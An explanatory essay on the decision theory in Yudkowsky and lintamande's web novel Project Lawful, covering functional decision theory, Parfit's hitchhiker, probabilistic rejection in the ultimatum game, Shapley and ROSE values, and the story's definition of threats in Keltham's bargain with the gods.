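# Decision theory in Project Lawful: unfair offers, threats and functional decision theory

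## The story, its idea of Law, and the decision theory behind it

Project Lawful, or planecrash, is a fantasy web novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky and a pseudonymous co-author, lintamande, wrote as a long series of forum posts, some of which include mathematics lectures. Yudkowsky, who posts as "Iarwain", co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that researches decision theory and the risks of advanced AI. Much of the plot depends on bargaining, and the characters bargain by a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky had already developed outside the fiction, partly with his MIRI colleague Nate Soares. Readers have therefore questioned the novel in a way that people more often question a paper. They ask whether it is rational to refuse an unfair offer when refusing leaves you worse off, and whether the theory really implies that you should ignore threats.

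Project Lawful is a glowfic, which Glowfic Wiki's *Glowfic guide compendium* defines as a cross between a text roleplay and a co-authored story. Each author writes certain characters and replies to the other's posts. Yudkowsky writes the hero, Keltham. Lintamande writes the heroine, Carissa Sevar, and most of the world around them, which comes from the role-playing game Pathfinder. The story had passed a million words by 2022 and finished at about 1.8 million, the length of some eighteen ordinary novels. The warnings on Glowfic Wiki's *planecrash* page include torture, abuse and a totalitarian state under literal Hell.

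Keltham comes from dath ilan, a fictional version of Earth whose people are unusually good at coordinating and where, according to Glowfic Wiki, everyone learns economics and decision theory. He dies in a plane crash and wakes in another universe, on a world called Golarion. He is in Cheliax, a poor medieval country ruled by the forces of Hell. Carissa, a wizard in its army, reports him to her government, which wants his knowledge and hides from him what Cheliax is. According to L Rudolf L's review *Planecrash* (2024), Carissa and a picked group of agents then try to get as much science out of Keltham as they can before he learns the truth, and hope that by then they will have shifted his morals toward their own.

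Keltham wants to get rich by starting an industrial revolution. He tells Carissa that her universe has no "explicit math about inexploitable equilibria", infers that it must lack a vast amount of other knowledge too, and starts by teaching logic. The mathematics in his lectures is real and, according to TV Tropes, correct. But Keltham is a teenager with no teaching experience, and the lectures can be hard to learn from.

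### Law

Keltham calls his subject Law, meaning the mathematics of sound thought and action. Its parts are Validity, Probability, Utility and Coordination. The first three follow a pattern of stating requirements that any sensible answer should meet, then proving that only one mathematical structure meets them. L Rudolf L considers this the central method of Yudkowsky's whole philosophy.

Validity is logic. An argument is valid when its conclusion holds in every case in which its premises hold, whatever the argument is about. If nothing in a box is both red and blue, and this ball from the box is red, then the ball is not blue, in any universe. Keltham teaches first-order logic, the standard system for reasoning with "all" and "some". Its attraction is that whatever follows from a set of premises can also be proved from them, a property called completeness. L Rudolf L still ranks it as the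 least convincing instance of the pattern, because it is too weak to uniquely describe even the counting numbers.

The case for Probability rests on Dutch books, which are sets of bets that lose money however things turn out. Someone who thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely, and also thinks a dry day is 60% likely, will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. They spend $1.20 and are certain to get back only $1. A related theorem shows that people who respond to new evidence in any way other than Bayes' rule prescribes are also open to a sure loss. The argument for Utility is similar. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a cent for each swap around the circle and end up with what they started with, three cents poorer. Anyone who avoids such traps (and meets some further technical conditions) chooses as if they gave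 each outcome a number and preferred the option with the highest expected number. Keltham is shocked to meet people who do otherwise, and calls it "being so chaotic that it violates coherence theorems".

Keltham introduces coordination as "less beautiful in its mathematics than the first three", and describes it as agents acting at the same time in a way that gets them all more of what they want than acting separately would. No theorem picks out a single solution, but the dath ilani have a lot of practice, including an annual exercise in overthrowing the government. Keltham claims that if a tyranny ever arose in dath ilan, everyone would wait for some conspicuous moment, such as a solar eclipse, and rebel together.

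Keltham is surer that Validity, Probability and Utility hold in Golarion, where spells work and the chemistry may be different, than he is of why the local snowflakes have sixfold symmetry. A proof would hold even if physics were different. *Keltham on Becoming more Truth-Oriented*, an excerpt from the story, gives the example of someone who writes a conclusion at the bottom of a page and only then fills in arguments above it. The conclusion is already as right or wrong as it will ever be, and the arguments can improve it only if they might have led the writer to erase it. This kind of Law is not a command, so nobody can grant an exemption from it, and a person who ignores it is wrong more often.

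This seems right about the theorems but less certain about their use. Circular preferences can lose money in any world, but whether they do in Golarion depends on whether anyone there will take the money. Coordination, which includes fair division and threats, is the most open to doubt of the four because its results depend on what the other agents are like. Fair division and threats also depend on a further topic that Keltham calls Decision, known outside the fiction as decision theory. In the list *Keltham's Lectures in Project Lawful*, he first skips past it to "a lesser fragment of Coordination", and takes up its harder mathematics in the next lecture on cooperation.

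### Parfit's hitchhiker

A decision theory is a rule for choosing among options, given what one wants and believes. The standard academic rule, causal decision theory (CDT), is to choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. An agent using CDT imagines taking each act, changes only what that act would cause, and compares the expected outcomes.

The philosopher Derek Parfit's hitchhiker problem shows a difficulty with this. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a selfish traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the traveller will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the traveller, dying would be as bad as losing $1,000,000.

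Once the traveller reaches the city, nothing can undo the rescue, so paying at the cash machine would only lose the traveller $1,000. CDT therefore forbids it. The traveller is clever enough to foresee this while still in the desert, so a promise to pay would be a lie. The driver will very probably see that and drive off, even though the traveller has applied CDT correctly at every step.

Suppose the driver misreads one traveller in a hundred, honest or dishonest, and count death as a loss of $1,000,000. A traveller who really would pay loses $1,000 in 99 cases and dies in the hundredth, for an average loss of $10,990. A traveller who promises but would not pay dies in 99 cases and rides free in one, for an average loss of $990,000. On these figures, the traveller who would pay does better as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

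A follower of CDT can see this in the desert, and would gladly sign a binding contract there, because signing would cause the rescue. Without the contract, though, they would not pay on arrival. Yudkowsky and Soares find this odd. They argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it should also be rational to act predictably as though one had, and save the cost of the contract. An agent who chooses by policy does this. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each situation, and the agent looks for the policy that does best overall, counting its effect on anyone who can foresee it. Since a policy of paying on arrival gets the traveller to the city and a policy of keeping the money mostly does not, the traveller pays without having signed or sworn anything.

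Defenders of CDT have a stock reply that problems of this family reward irrationality, and that a theory is not at fault for doing badly when someone hands out prizes for foolishness. Some problems do reward irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a predictor who rewards only people who always pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which is no reason to start choosing that way. But the driver cares only about the payment, and will give a lift to any traveller who would predictably pay, however that traveller reasons. Some causal theorists accept the consequence and hold that a rational agent may wish beforehand to be bound to pay and still be right not to pay once in the city. The disagreement is over whether to judge the rationality of the single act at the moment of acting or of the policy it belongs to. The sums above favour the payer only on the second view, which is Yudkowsky's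 and the story's.

L Rudolf L mentions a simpler objection, that the moral might just be not to be so selfish. Most people would pay out of gratitude or shame. But a decision theory is supposed to work whatever its user wants, including for a selfish traveller who wants to live.

### Functional decision theory and acausal reasoning

Yudkowsky and Soares propose replacing CDT with functional decision theory (FDT). An agent following FDT treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results across all the places where anyone runs or predicts that function. A CDT agent considers only the effects of this one physical act.

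The paper's opening example is a prisoner's dilemma between twins who know that they reason identically. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000. If both defect, each gets $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. The twins sit in separate rooms and cannot affect each other's choice. A follower of CDT therefore reasons that defecting adds $1,000 whatever the other twin does, and defects. The other twin does the same, so each gets $1,000. A follower of FDT reasons that the other twin will reach the same conclusion, whatever it is, and therefore cooperates.

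Yudkowsky and Soares call the relation between the twins subjunctive dependence. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they are computing the same sum, though neither causes the other's answer. Correlation alone is not enough. If both calculators happen to be pink, painting one green would tell nobody anything about the other. Subjunctive dependence also connects the driver's prediction in the desert to the traveller's decision. To judge whether the traveller will pay, the driver has to form some model of how the traveller decides, so a version of that decision happens in the driver's head before the traveller makes the real one at the cash machine.

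Acting on such a link between one's own choice and another's prediction of it is called acausal reasoning. The driver's prediction and the traveller's act agree because both depend on how the traveller decides, not because the payment causes the earlier rescue. The traveller chooses with that in mind, and therefore has less reason to pay if the prediction is less accurate. If the driver tossed a coin to decide whom to pick up, FDT too would have the traveller keep the $1,000.

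Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) and Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (2010) were close forerunners of FDT. In updateless decision theory, an agent keeps to the policy that looked best before it made any observations. The family as a whole is called logical decision theory (LDT).

FDT asks what would happen if a function gave a different output, but a function that outputs "pay" on a given input does so of logical necessity. Asking what would happen if it output "keep the money" is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 equalled some other number. FDT's inventors, Yudkowsky and Soares, concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such questions and call this the theory's main drawback relative to CDT. They expect the difficulty to be technical, since people manage in practice to think about how others will predict them. L Rudolf L thinks FDT is a good idea, "if somewhat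 underspecified", and adds that academic philosophers have engaged with it too little for there to be any consensus in its favour.

### The ultimatum game

Unlike the driver's bargain, most bargains don't start with a set price. The simplest model of them is the ultimatum game. In the version in Yudkowsky's *Ultimatum Game* (2016), an experimenter puts up $10 for two players who will play only once. The proposer offers one split of the money. If the responder accepts, each player gets the proposed share. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* classes this as a sequential game, because the responder moves after seeing the proposer's offer.

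Yudkowsky's everyday counterpart is the sale of a used car. The only seller in town values the car at $5,000 and the only buyer values it at $8,000, so a sale creates $3,000 of gain, and any price in between leaves both better off. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the seller faces the same choice as a responder offered $1 out of $10, which is to take a tenth of the gain or leave both sides with none.

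According to CDT, the responder should accept $1, because the proposer has already moved and accepting causes the responder to be $1 richer than rejecting would. The same argument applies to any positive sum. If both players follow CDT and know this about each other, the proposer has no reason to offer more than $1, so the proposer keeps $9 and the responder takes the dollar. Real people mostly do not play this way. In one set of results that Yudkowsky quotes, only 20% of responders accepted $1, and by CDT's standard the other 80% were irrational.

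## How dath ilani children learn to answer an unfair offer

Dath ilani children also reject some low offers, but at random, with odds they have worked out. They learn this by dividing jellychips. Two children solve a puzzle at a pair of stations, and then one sets a dial from 0 to 12 to propose a split of 12 jellychips. The other presses a button to accept or leaves it alone to reject. This is an ultimatum game, and the obvious fair split is 6:6 if both children did the same work.

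If the proposer asks for 7 and leaves 5, the children learn to accept with a probability slightly below 6/7. Since 7 × 6/7 = 6, the proposer then expects slightly less than 6 and would have done better to offer 6:6. If the proposer asks for 8 and leaves 4, the children learn to accept with a probability a little further below 6/8, so that asking for 8 is slightly worse for the proposer than asking for 7.

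A supervising adult, called a Watcher, interrupts and insists that this is not retaliation. A child who wanted to retaliate would refuse outright, and the proposer would go from 6 jellychips to none for having asked for one too many. The rule only takes away what the proposer stood to gain by asking. In the story, the response is this mild because a bad offer may be an honest mistake, especially in anything more complicated than a game with a dial. The Watchers also tell the children that carrying out threats in real life is a much harder subject, which they won't study for several years. Some readers think even this mild refusal is a threat.

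### The rule in general

Let F be the proposer's fair share and x the amount the proposer demands. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects p times x, so demanding more than F leaves the proposer worse off than a fair offer would if p is below F/x. The responder picks a probability just below F/x, because a lower one would also deter the proposer but would wreck more deals. The gap between p and F/x widens slightly as x grows, which makes each greedier demand a little worse for the proposer.

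For $10 and a fair share of $5, leaving out the small gap, this gives:

| Offer to responder | Proposer keeps | Chance of acceptance | Responder expects | Responder expects if refusing everything under $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | always | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $4 | $6 | 5/6 (83%) | $3.33 | $0 |
| $3 | $7 | 5/7 (71%) | $2.14 | $0 |
| $2 | $8 | 5/8 (63%) | $1.25 | $0 |
| $1 | $9 | 5/9 (56%) | $0.56 | $0 |

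Flat refusal and graded rejection discourage low offers equally well. Graded rejection is better when a low offer arrives anyway, because the responder sometimes accepts it, and even at $1 does so more often than not. If the proposer has sworn in advance to offer $4 whatever happens, the responder still accepts five times in six, because accepting more often from people who swear such oaths would encourage the oaths.

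One reader suggested a neater-looking rule of accepting with a probability equal to the share offered (40% for $4, 10% for $1). This also makes an even split the proposer's best choice, but a responder who follows it rejects half of all fair offers and most of the unfair ones that the dath ilani would accept.

The rule wastes some jellychips even when both players are honest. If the proposer sincerely believes that 7:5 is fair and the responder sincerely believes that 6:6 is, about one deal in seven fails. The proposer averages just under 6 jellychips and the responder about 4.3, so about 1.7 of the 12 are wasted on average. Smaller disagreements waste much less. If one player thinks $5 is fair and the other offers $4.99, roughly one deal in 500 fails, whereas all of them would fail if the responder refused every unfair offer. The children also keep playing, and fewer offers fail as their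 ideas of fairness converge. Some children who accept an offer but think they got too much toss a jellychip back.

### What people do

We can compare the rule with the experimental results Yudkowsky quotes, in which only a fifth of responders accepted $1. Multiplying each offer's acceptance rate by the amount the proposer would keep gives the proposer's average earnings.

| Offer | People who accept | Proposer's average take | Acceptance under the rule |
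|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 | 100% |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 | 83% |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 | 71% |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 | 63% |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 | 56% |

People accept $4 offers about as often as the dath ilani rule says they should. They reject lower offers much more often than the rule would, so a proposer who tries to keep $9 averages less than $2 instead of nearly $5. People who score well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short quiz whose obvious answers are wrong, accept unfair offers more often. They accept $4 about 92% of the time, which is too often by dath ilani standards because a proposer facing them averages $5.52 by offering $4 and $4.95 by offering $5.

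These acceptance rates are averages over many people, so they don't show that anyone randomizes. A 45% acceptance rate at $3 could mean that 45% of people always take $3 and the rest never do. Either way, a proposer who offers $3 to a stranger has a 45% chance of acceptance.

Yudkowsky suggests that harshness might make sense among humans because some people are "doves", who accept nearly anything. Suppose you accept an offer of $3 out of $10 with a probability of 70%, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, and doves accept it with a probability of 90%, which gives the proposer $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a dove, and the proposer can't tell who is who, the proposer makes more on average by offering $3 than by offering $5. Everyone else then has to reject low offers more often than the rule requires to make up for the doves.

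People also seem to care what the proposer could have offered instead. Responders are far more willing to take $2 when the experimenter forbids higher offers, which a simple dislike of unequal outcomes would not explain. But groups of people respond differently, so there is no single human curve to compare with the rule. CORE Econ describes an experiment in which almost half of a group of Kenyan farmers rejected offers of 30%, while the other group behaved differently. The rule would reject about 29% of such offers.

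### Where the rule came from

Yudkowsky set out the idea before the novel, in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), which he wrote after a MIRI workshop. The example is a four-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents who can read each other's source code. In each round, they get 3 points each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Over the four rounds, each agent gets 12 points if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect.

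Now the other agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided that you cooperate in all four. You would get 9 and it would get 14. Although 9 is better than 8, Yudkowsky would refuse, because agents who can see that you accept such bargains will never offer you anything else.

The new part concerns an agent that honestly thinks 12:12 is too generous to you, and that 11 for you and 13 for itself would be fair. Accepting 11:13 would reward it for its opinion. Accepting 10:11 would not, because it would have got 12 by agreeing with you. Both of you would still do better than 8. The principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one.

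In 2013 this required an actual bargain that was slightly bad for both sides. The jellychip rule creates one with a lottery, so both children expect less than the fair 6. Yudkowsky asked whether the principle was already in the literature, and someone suggested the economist Thomas Schelling but could not say where in his work.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed a different rule, which gives each player the share that the other player considers fair for them. If two players each think they deserve 7 of the 12 jellychips, each gets 5 and only 2 are lost. A player's claim affects only what the other player gets, so nobody gains or loses by exaggerating. One commenter imagined "pirates", who look after their own payoff first and, when that is equal, prefer whatever is worst for everyone else. Under Armstrong's rule, a pirate can exaggerate to reduce the other player's share without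 reducing its own. Even a tiny penalty for unfairness would stop it. The words "slightly less than" in the jellychip rule provide such a penalty, because at exactly 6/7 the proposer would have no reason to prefer 6:6 to 7:5.

Some waste may be unavoidable, because Armstrong had earlier proved that no bargaining solution can both capture every available gain and leave the players no incentive to misreport what they want. Yudkowsky's scheme is meant to remove that incentive while giving up as little of the gain as possible. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) later formalized the 2013 idea for any number of players, each with a "fair set" of outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

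### Where the fair point comes from

None of this defines what is fair. The 2013 version assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome and addresses what to do once you have it.

A greedy player might therefore declare that $9 is the fair share for a responder. A proposer who thinks $5 is fair can apply the same rule by offering $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9, and otherwise offering less and being rejected. The greedy responder then averages slightly less than $5 and would have done better to ask for $5. So overstating your fair share gains you nothing against someone who follows the rule, though it destroys a good deal of money. The rule lets people with different ideas of a fair split deal with each other, but it works well only if those ideas are reasonably close.

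Money makes an even split look more natural than it is. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing apples, and Bob says each apple is worth 2 units of utility to him and only 1 to Alice. Doubling all of Bob's numbers would not change any of his choices, so the numbers can't settle who should get more apples, and the split needs some other basis.

Keltham's answer is the Shapley value, which he teaches in *some dath ilani are more Chaotic than others, but*, one of the novel's threads. A member's Shapley value is the average amount they add to a group when its members join one at a time, taken over every possible order of joining. In the ultimatum game neither player can produce anything alone, so whoever joins second adds the whole $10. Each player joins second in half of the orders, so each should get $5.

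Keltham's class works a harder case. Three people hold tokens marked 2, 3 and 5, and a group earns as many jellychips as the product of its tokens. All three together earn 30. The holder of the 5 adds 5 jellychips when joining first (which happens in two of the six orders), 8 when joining after the 2 alone, 12 after the 3 alone, and 24 when joining last (again in two orders). The average is 13. The same sum gives 10 to the holder of the 3 and 7 to the holder of the 2, and the shares add up to 30. Keltham then names four properties that a fair formula ought to have:

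- Identical players get identical shares.
- The shares use up the whole total.
- The reward for two games played together is the sum of the rewards for each.
- Players who never add anything get nothing.

The Shapley value is the only formula with all four.

Dath ilani children meet a version of the problem when one side of the jellychip puzzle is harder than the other. Someone suggests that both players rate their effort from 0 to 12 and divide the 12 jellychips in that ratio. Suppose the work is as bad for Aylick as losing 3 jellychips, and for Brogue as losing 1. Under the children's method, Aylick gets 9 jellychips and Brogue gets 3, which leaves Aylick 6 ahead after subtracting effort and Brogue only 2 ahead. But as one reader worked out, the real gain is 8 jellychips, because their effort offsets 4 of the 12, and the Shapley value divides that gain equally. Aylick then gets 7 and Brogue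 gets 5, so each is 4 ahead.

Both methods depend on honest reports of effort. If Brogue falsely claims to have worked as hard as Aylick, he gets 6 jellychips under either method, which is 3 more than his honest share under the children's method and 1 more under the Shapley value. Keltham's pupils in Golarion, who are less used to honesty, ignore effort and split 6:6. They argue that this evens out over time and leaves nothing to lie about.

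L Rudolf L's review suggested that anyone who departs from the Shapley value will somewhere do something provably dumb. A reader rightly objected that a different idea of fairness doesn't expose a person to a sure loss, as inconsistent betting odds or circular preferences can. The theorem behind the Shapley value shows only that it follows from a particular list of properties, and someone who drops one of them can get a different answer. L Rudolf L largely conceded this.

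One side can also exploit the Shapley value by adding parties with vetoes. Another reader wrote a parody in which Hell agrees to Keltham's formula at once, then mentions that a devil has a veto over the contract. Since the deal needs all three parties, Keltham, Cheliax and the devil each get a third. Then it turns out that a committee of devils has vetoes. With 98 of them, Keltham's share would be one hundredth.

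In September 2022 a reader who had been trying to predict the novel's ending published an alternative, the ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value. The players go in a random order. The first player assumes that without a payment the other will do whatever suits them best, and pays them just enough to choose what makes the players' combined payoff largest. The ROSE value is the average of the results over all the orders.

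Suppose Bob can do something worth $41 to himself and $10 to Alice, or something worth $30 to himself and $50 to her, and Alice's only possible action is to pay him. She pays him slightly over $11 to choose the second, leaving him with just over $41 and her with just under $39. Now Bob builds a machine that would leave him with $40 and Alice $60 in debt. An older solution, the CoCo value, starts from the worst fight the players could have, so it would now give Bob $90 and leave Alice $10 in debt. The ROSE value still gives him $41, because he would never run the machine for its own sake.

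The inventor did not consider the problem solved. A threat that spoils only some of the victim's options can still benefit the person making it slightly, and games without money can have several ROSE values. A commenter added the case of a baker who has already spent $1 on ingredients and can now only hand over the loaf or throw it away. The ROSE value gives the baker a cent. To cover the ingredients, the baker has to make the deal before baking.

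It is also unclear whether players should revise their fair point when others keep rejecting their offers. Children who grow up together can do this safely enough. Strangers, however, could exploit a player who is willing to revise. But if players refuse to revise, a large share of complicated deals could fail, because honest estimates of fairness may differ widely in such deals.

### Offers that come back

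The rule assumes that a rejection ends the bargaining. If the proposer can try again and the responder treats every offer separately, the rule fails badly. With 12 jellychips to split, the proposer can start by demanding 11, which the responder accepts with a probability of about 6/11. After each rejection the proposer demands one fewer, down to 6. On average, the proposer ends up with about 10.3 jellychips and the responder with about 1.7.

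Considering only fair offers after the first rejection doesn't fix the problem. In the $10 game, a proposer can open with 9:1, which the responder accepts about half the time, and fall back on 5:5. The proposer then averages about $7 and the responder about $3. The opening offer alone is worth nearly $5 to the proposer, so any further chance of a deal takes the proposer above the fair share. If a fair second offer is sure to succeed, the responder has to refuse every unfair first offer.

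Readers have proposed doing this with anyone who haggles. You could reject the opening offer, explain your policy, and make clear that the next rejection will be final. Or you could reject and make counteroffers until the other side stops changing its offer, then roll the dice once, on that last offer.

Both repairs have a drawback when the other side has an honest reason to come back. A buyer may walk away, find that the alternative was worse than expected, and return with a higher offer. Either side may also learn more about the goods. A responder who won't reopen talks loses those trades, while one who will reopen them can't always tell whether the other side has new information or is using a tactic. Nobody in the discussion had a strategy that avoided both problems.

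Yudkowsky's 2013 post gives a related warning that offering a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price is no penalty if the buyer can get the same offer from another seller and end up with the full number. The responder has to take into account what the other side can get elsewhere.

### A pay negotiation

At least one reader has tried graded rejection at work. *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes how its writer, who ran a risk analytics team at a financial technology company, gave the boss a list of the probabilities of staying after each possible result of the annual performance review. The probability was 100% after the highest rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% after being put on a performance improvement plan. The rating was average, and the writer rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die and stayed.

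No one can tell whether the schedule affected the rating. The boss did not see the roll. The writer had offered a cryptographic proof that the roll was fair, but the company thought it unnecessary. The writer also did not want to give early notice of leaving if the die came up low. Commenters doubted that this would be received as well at companies less used to quantified risk, where colleagues might remember the writer as someone who plays tricky games after a disappointing review. Another commenter pointed out that a boss could reply that the ratings were already fixed and wish the employee luck with the dice.

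## What counts as a threat, and Keltham's bargain with the gods

Dath ilan's policy is not to give in to threats, though its children have to wait several years for the lessons on them. Readers often illustrate the policy with aliens who threaten to destroy the universe unless they get $5, in which case dath ilan would refuse to pay and let them destroy it.

Dath ilan refuses because paying encourages threats. Aliens who can predict the refusal have nothing to gain from making the demand. If dath ilan would pay, anyone with a suitable weapon could collect $5 and then come back for more. As with the hitchhiker, the dath ilani judge the whole policy rather than the single act. If a demand arrives anyway, from aliens who predict badly or don't care, the dath ilani accept losing everything over $5.

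This baffled one reader at first, because powerful people on Earth make worse demands all the time, and humanity would be gone if everyone chose destruction over giving in. The reader later came to agree with it, partly because a being irrational enough to destroy a universe over $5 will probably destroy it eventually anyway. The policy also seemed to suit institutions better than individuals. A government can announce that it doesn't negotiate with terrorists. Companies can agree never to pay ransomware gangs, which costs them more than paying at first but may leave them with fewer gangs to deal with.

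### Threats and warnings

The policy would be disastrous if it covered every demand that came with an unpleasant alternative. For example, a homeowner who ignored, on principle, a bank's warning to pay the mortgage or face foreclosure would lose the house.

In the story's sense, a harm is a threat only if the person announcing it would not choose it apart from its effect on the target's behaviour. This can be checked by asking whether the person would still have a reason to do it if the target were never going to respond. The bank would repossess houses even if the prospect had never frightened anyone into paying, because selling them gets its money back. A landlord would still evict a tenant who never pays, because someone else would pay rent for the same rooms. But the aliens get nothing from destroying the universe, and announce it only because someone might pay them not to.

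One reader applied this to criminal law. Sending all killers to one place (Japan, in the reader's example) makes sense as a way to keep them away from everyone else, even if it deters nobody from killing. Crucifying people who don't pay their taxes makes sense only if it frightens others into paying. The objection in the novel to the second kind of law is that a society relying on it would stop working if its citizens became more rational.

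By that standard, a good deal of punishment on Earth is a threat. Another reader objected that a clever person on Earth still shouldn't ignore it, because the state has good reason to make an example of one offender. The reply was that a whole society of clever people would overthrow a government that treated them unfairly, which may be true but is little help to a clever person acting alone.

Game theorists have a similar definition. Alice threatens Bob if she says she will respond to some action of his in a way that hurts them both. If her response would benefit her, Bob should expect it anyway, and telling him is only a warning. Suppose a company tells a supplier to cut its prices by 5% or lose the contract. If the company has found another supplier who is 5% cheaper, this is a warning, and the supplier is better off for hearing it. If the company has no such alternative and hopes it won't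 have to follow through, this is a threat, and the supplier would have been better off if the company had expected it not to read the message.

The same words can be a threat or a description of what the speaker would do anyway. An armed burglar might say "Your money or your life" to a householder. If the neighbours would hear a shot, the burglar may prefer leaving empty-handed to firing, which makes the words a threat. If killing the householder would make it easier to escape, the burglar may simply be describing what they will do, but then the householder has little reason to expect to survive after paying.

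Keltham also speaks through an imperfect translation system, into a language that lacks words for many simple ideas in game theory. One reader therefore thinks "threat" loosely translates a more exact dath ilani concept, and doubts that anyone on Earth knows enough mathematics to define that concept.

### The bargain over Creation

The main plot depends on this definition. According to one reader's summary, certain gods and coalitions of gods could destroy the world. All the gods understand decision theory, so none can extort the others by threatening to do it. But they will compromise with anyone who would honestly prefer destroying the world to leaving it as it is, and they have ways of checking. The world Keltham arrives in is the result of such compromises, and everyone who could destroy it prefers not to.

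Mortals do badly under this arrangement, and a substantial fraction of them go to Hell, where devils torture them for eternity. Keltham gradually realizes this and decides that he would rather destroy Creation than let it continue. That preference would make the gods bargain with him if he also had the power to carry it out. Destruction would be his walk-away outcome, which is what he would do if the talks failed. It would not be a threat, because he would choose it even if nobody could offer him anything to stop.

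Carissa wants to overthrow Hell too, but she thinks ceasing to exist is far worse than going there. So if she had Keltham's weapons and made the same demand, it would be a threat, and the gods could ignore it. Keltham's preference partly reflects what he expects to happen to the dead. He died in one universe and woke up in another, and he thinks there are strong arguments that other people would too.

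At the end of the story, Keltham uses an artifact called the Starstone to become a minor god. He then builds weapons that can destroy the world, using physics the other gods don't know, and announces what he will do if they can't agree. The gods agree to shut down Hell, to stop holding back mortal technology, and to make a few improvements to mortal life that take few resources. Keltham puts himself into long-term stasis to see whether he will find a future version of the world less alienating.

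Nethys, the god of knowledge, magic and destruction, wants this to happen. He can see alternate versions of Golarion, so he has already watched several versions of the story and knows what Keltham is planning. He prefers the new settlement to the old one, but he also prefers the old one to destruction, so a demand from him would be a threat. If Keltham succeeded only because of Nethys's help, the other gods would treat Keltham as Nethys's pawn and refuse to negotiate, and Creation would probably end because Keltham is not bluffing.

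Nethys therefore limits himself to interventions that all the major gods would approve of in retrospect. He reduces the collateral damage and nudges Keltham to be friendlier in the final talks. He never removes an obstacle until Keltham has shown that he can overcome it alone.

So sincerity is not quite enough. Keltham would want to destroy Creation no matter who had helped him. But if the gods bargained with every sincere destroyer, a god who couldn't make a credible threat could find and arm someone who really wanted to destroy the world. To prevent this, the gods also have to ask who arranged the demand. Readers have noticed a more ordinary version, in which a company sends an employee who isn't authorized to change its terms. The customer should respond as if the company had made the offer itself.

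Keltham suspects that he may have been a sort of weapon from the start, put in Golarion by some distant entity because that was the easiest way to stop something it objected to. By the reasoning that restrains Nethys, whether this would make Keltham's demand a threat depends on whether the entity would also rather see Creation destroyed than left alone.

### Why Keltham won't dull his pain

In the thread *the meeting of their minds*, Keltham and Carissa have both used magic to become far more intelligent, and they read each other's thoughts. Keltham hopes she will find a safer way to rescue the souls in Hell. She looks for an easy solution and finds none, but she learns that he has never tried to lessen his pain at the thought of killing everyone in Creation. He was afraid that Pharasma, the goddess whose Creation it is, might see this as changing himself in order to extort her.

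His reasoning starts with an ideally coherent agent, one whose choices all serve a single consistent set of preferences. Suppose this agent has nearly decided to destroy Creation and could make itself mind doing so less. The change would most probably not affect what it does. But if Creation turned out to be different from how it appears, the altered agent might go ahead where the original would have stopped. By the original agent's standards, the change therefore brings an expected loss and no compensating gain.

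Keltham argues that a coherent agent doesn't need to restrict its own future choices to look more determined. When being predictable would help, the agent "can just predictably do that thing". In the game of chicken, two cars race towards each other and the first driver to swerve loses. A driver might throw the steering wheel out of the window, but this helps only a driver who would otherwise have swerved. Likewise, an agent that makes itself readier to destroy the world gives others reason to suspect that it was not ready before.

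Keltham knows he was never so coherent. If he was going to destroy Creation either way, suffering over it would seem to achieve nothing. But the original Keltham might have flinched at the last moment, or might have expected, deep down, that Pharasma would give in to a harder version of himself and he would never have to go through with it. In either case, dulling the pain would have created a willingness to destroy the world that he didn't already have, and he would have been using his later self much as Nethys might have used him. Keltham doesn't think this is mostly what was going on, but he leaves the pain alone just in case.

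Keltham doesn't deliberately dwell on it, and he keeps looking for alternatives to destroying the universe. Once he is wise enough to think about his plan without feeling the pain, he does so, but he intends to bring the feelings back when he makes his last decision as a mortal. He doesn't dare to remake himself as a happier and more complete person, because that person's reasons for destroying the world might be too far from the original Keltham's.

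Under the story's standard, it matters why a person came to have a preference, as well as whether the preference is sincere. This closes a loophole. One reader imagined someone who has altered their own brain to reject any split worse than 9:1 in their favour. The refusal would be sincere, and two such people would get nothing from each other. If only sincerity mattered, everyone would have a reason to make this kind of change first, which leads to a commitment race.

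But reasons are harder to check than preferences. Readers discussed a related definition, on which a threat is a harm done "on purpose" to someone. One objected that an agent's source code just does things, and asked what "on purpose" could mean. Another suggested asking what the agent would have done if the victim hadn't minded. By that test, aliens who build a highway through an inhabited planet because it is the shortest route aren't threatening anybody, unless they would have gone around if the inhabitants hadn't cared. The test may work for highways, but Keltham, who can inspect his own mind in extraordinary detail, still isn't sure enough of his motives to risk relying on it.

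### Refusing an unfair offer

In July 2026 readers were still discussing whether rejecting unfair offers in the ultimatum game is a threat. A responder who turns down $4 out of $10 loses $4 and costs the proposer $6. Nobody would do this except to influence what proposers offer, which seems to make it a threat by the definition above. It also fits the game theorists' definition, since both players lose. The dath ilani version, in which the responder rejects only some of these offers, reduces the harm but doesn't change its purpose.

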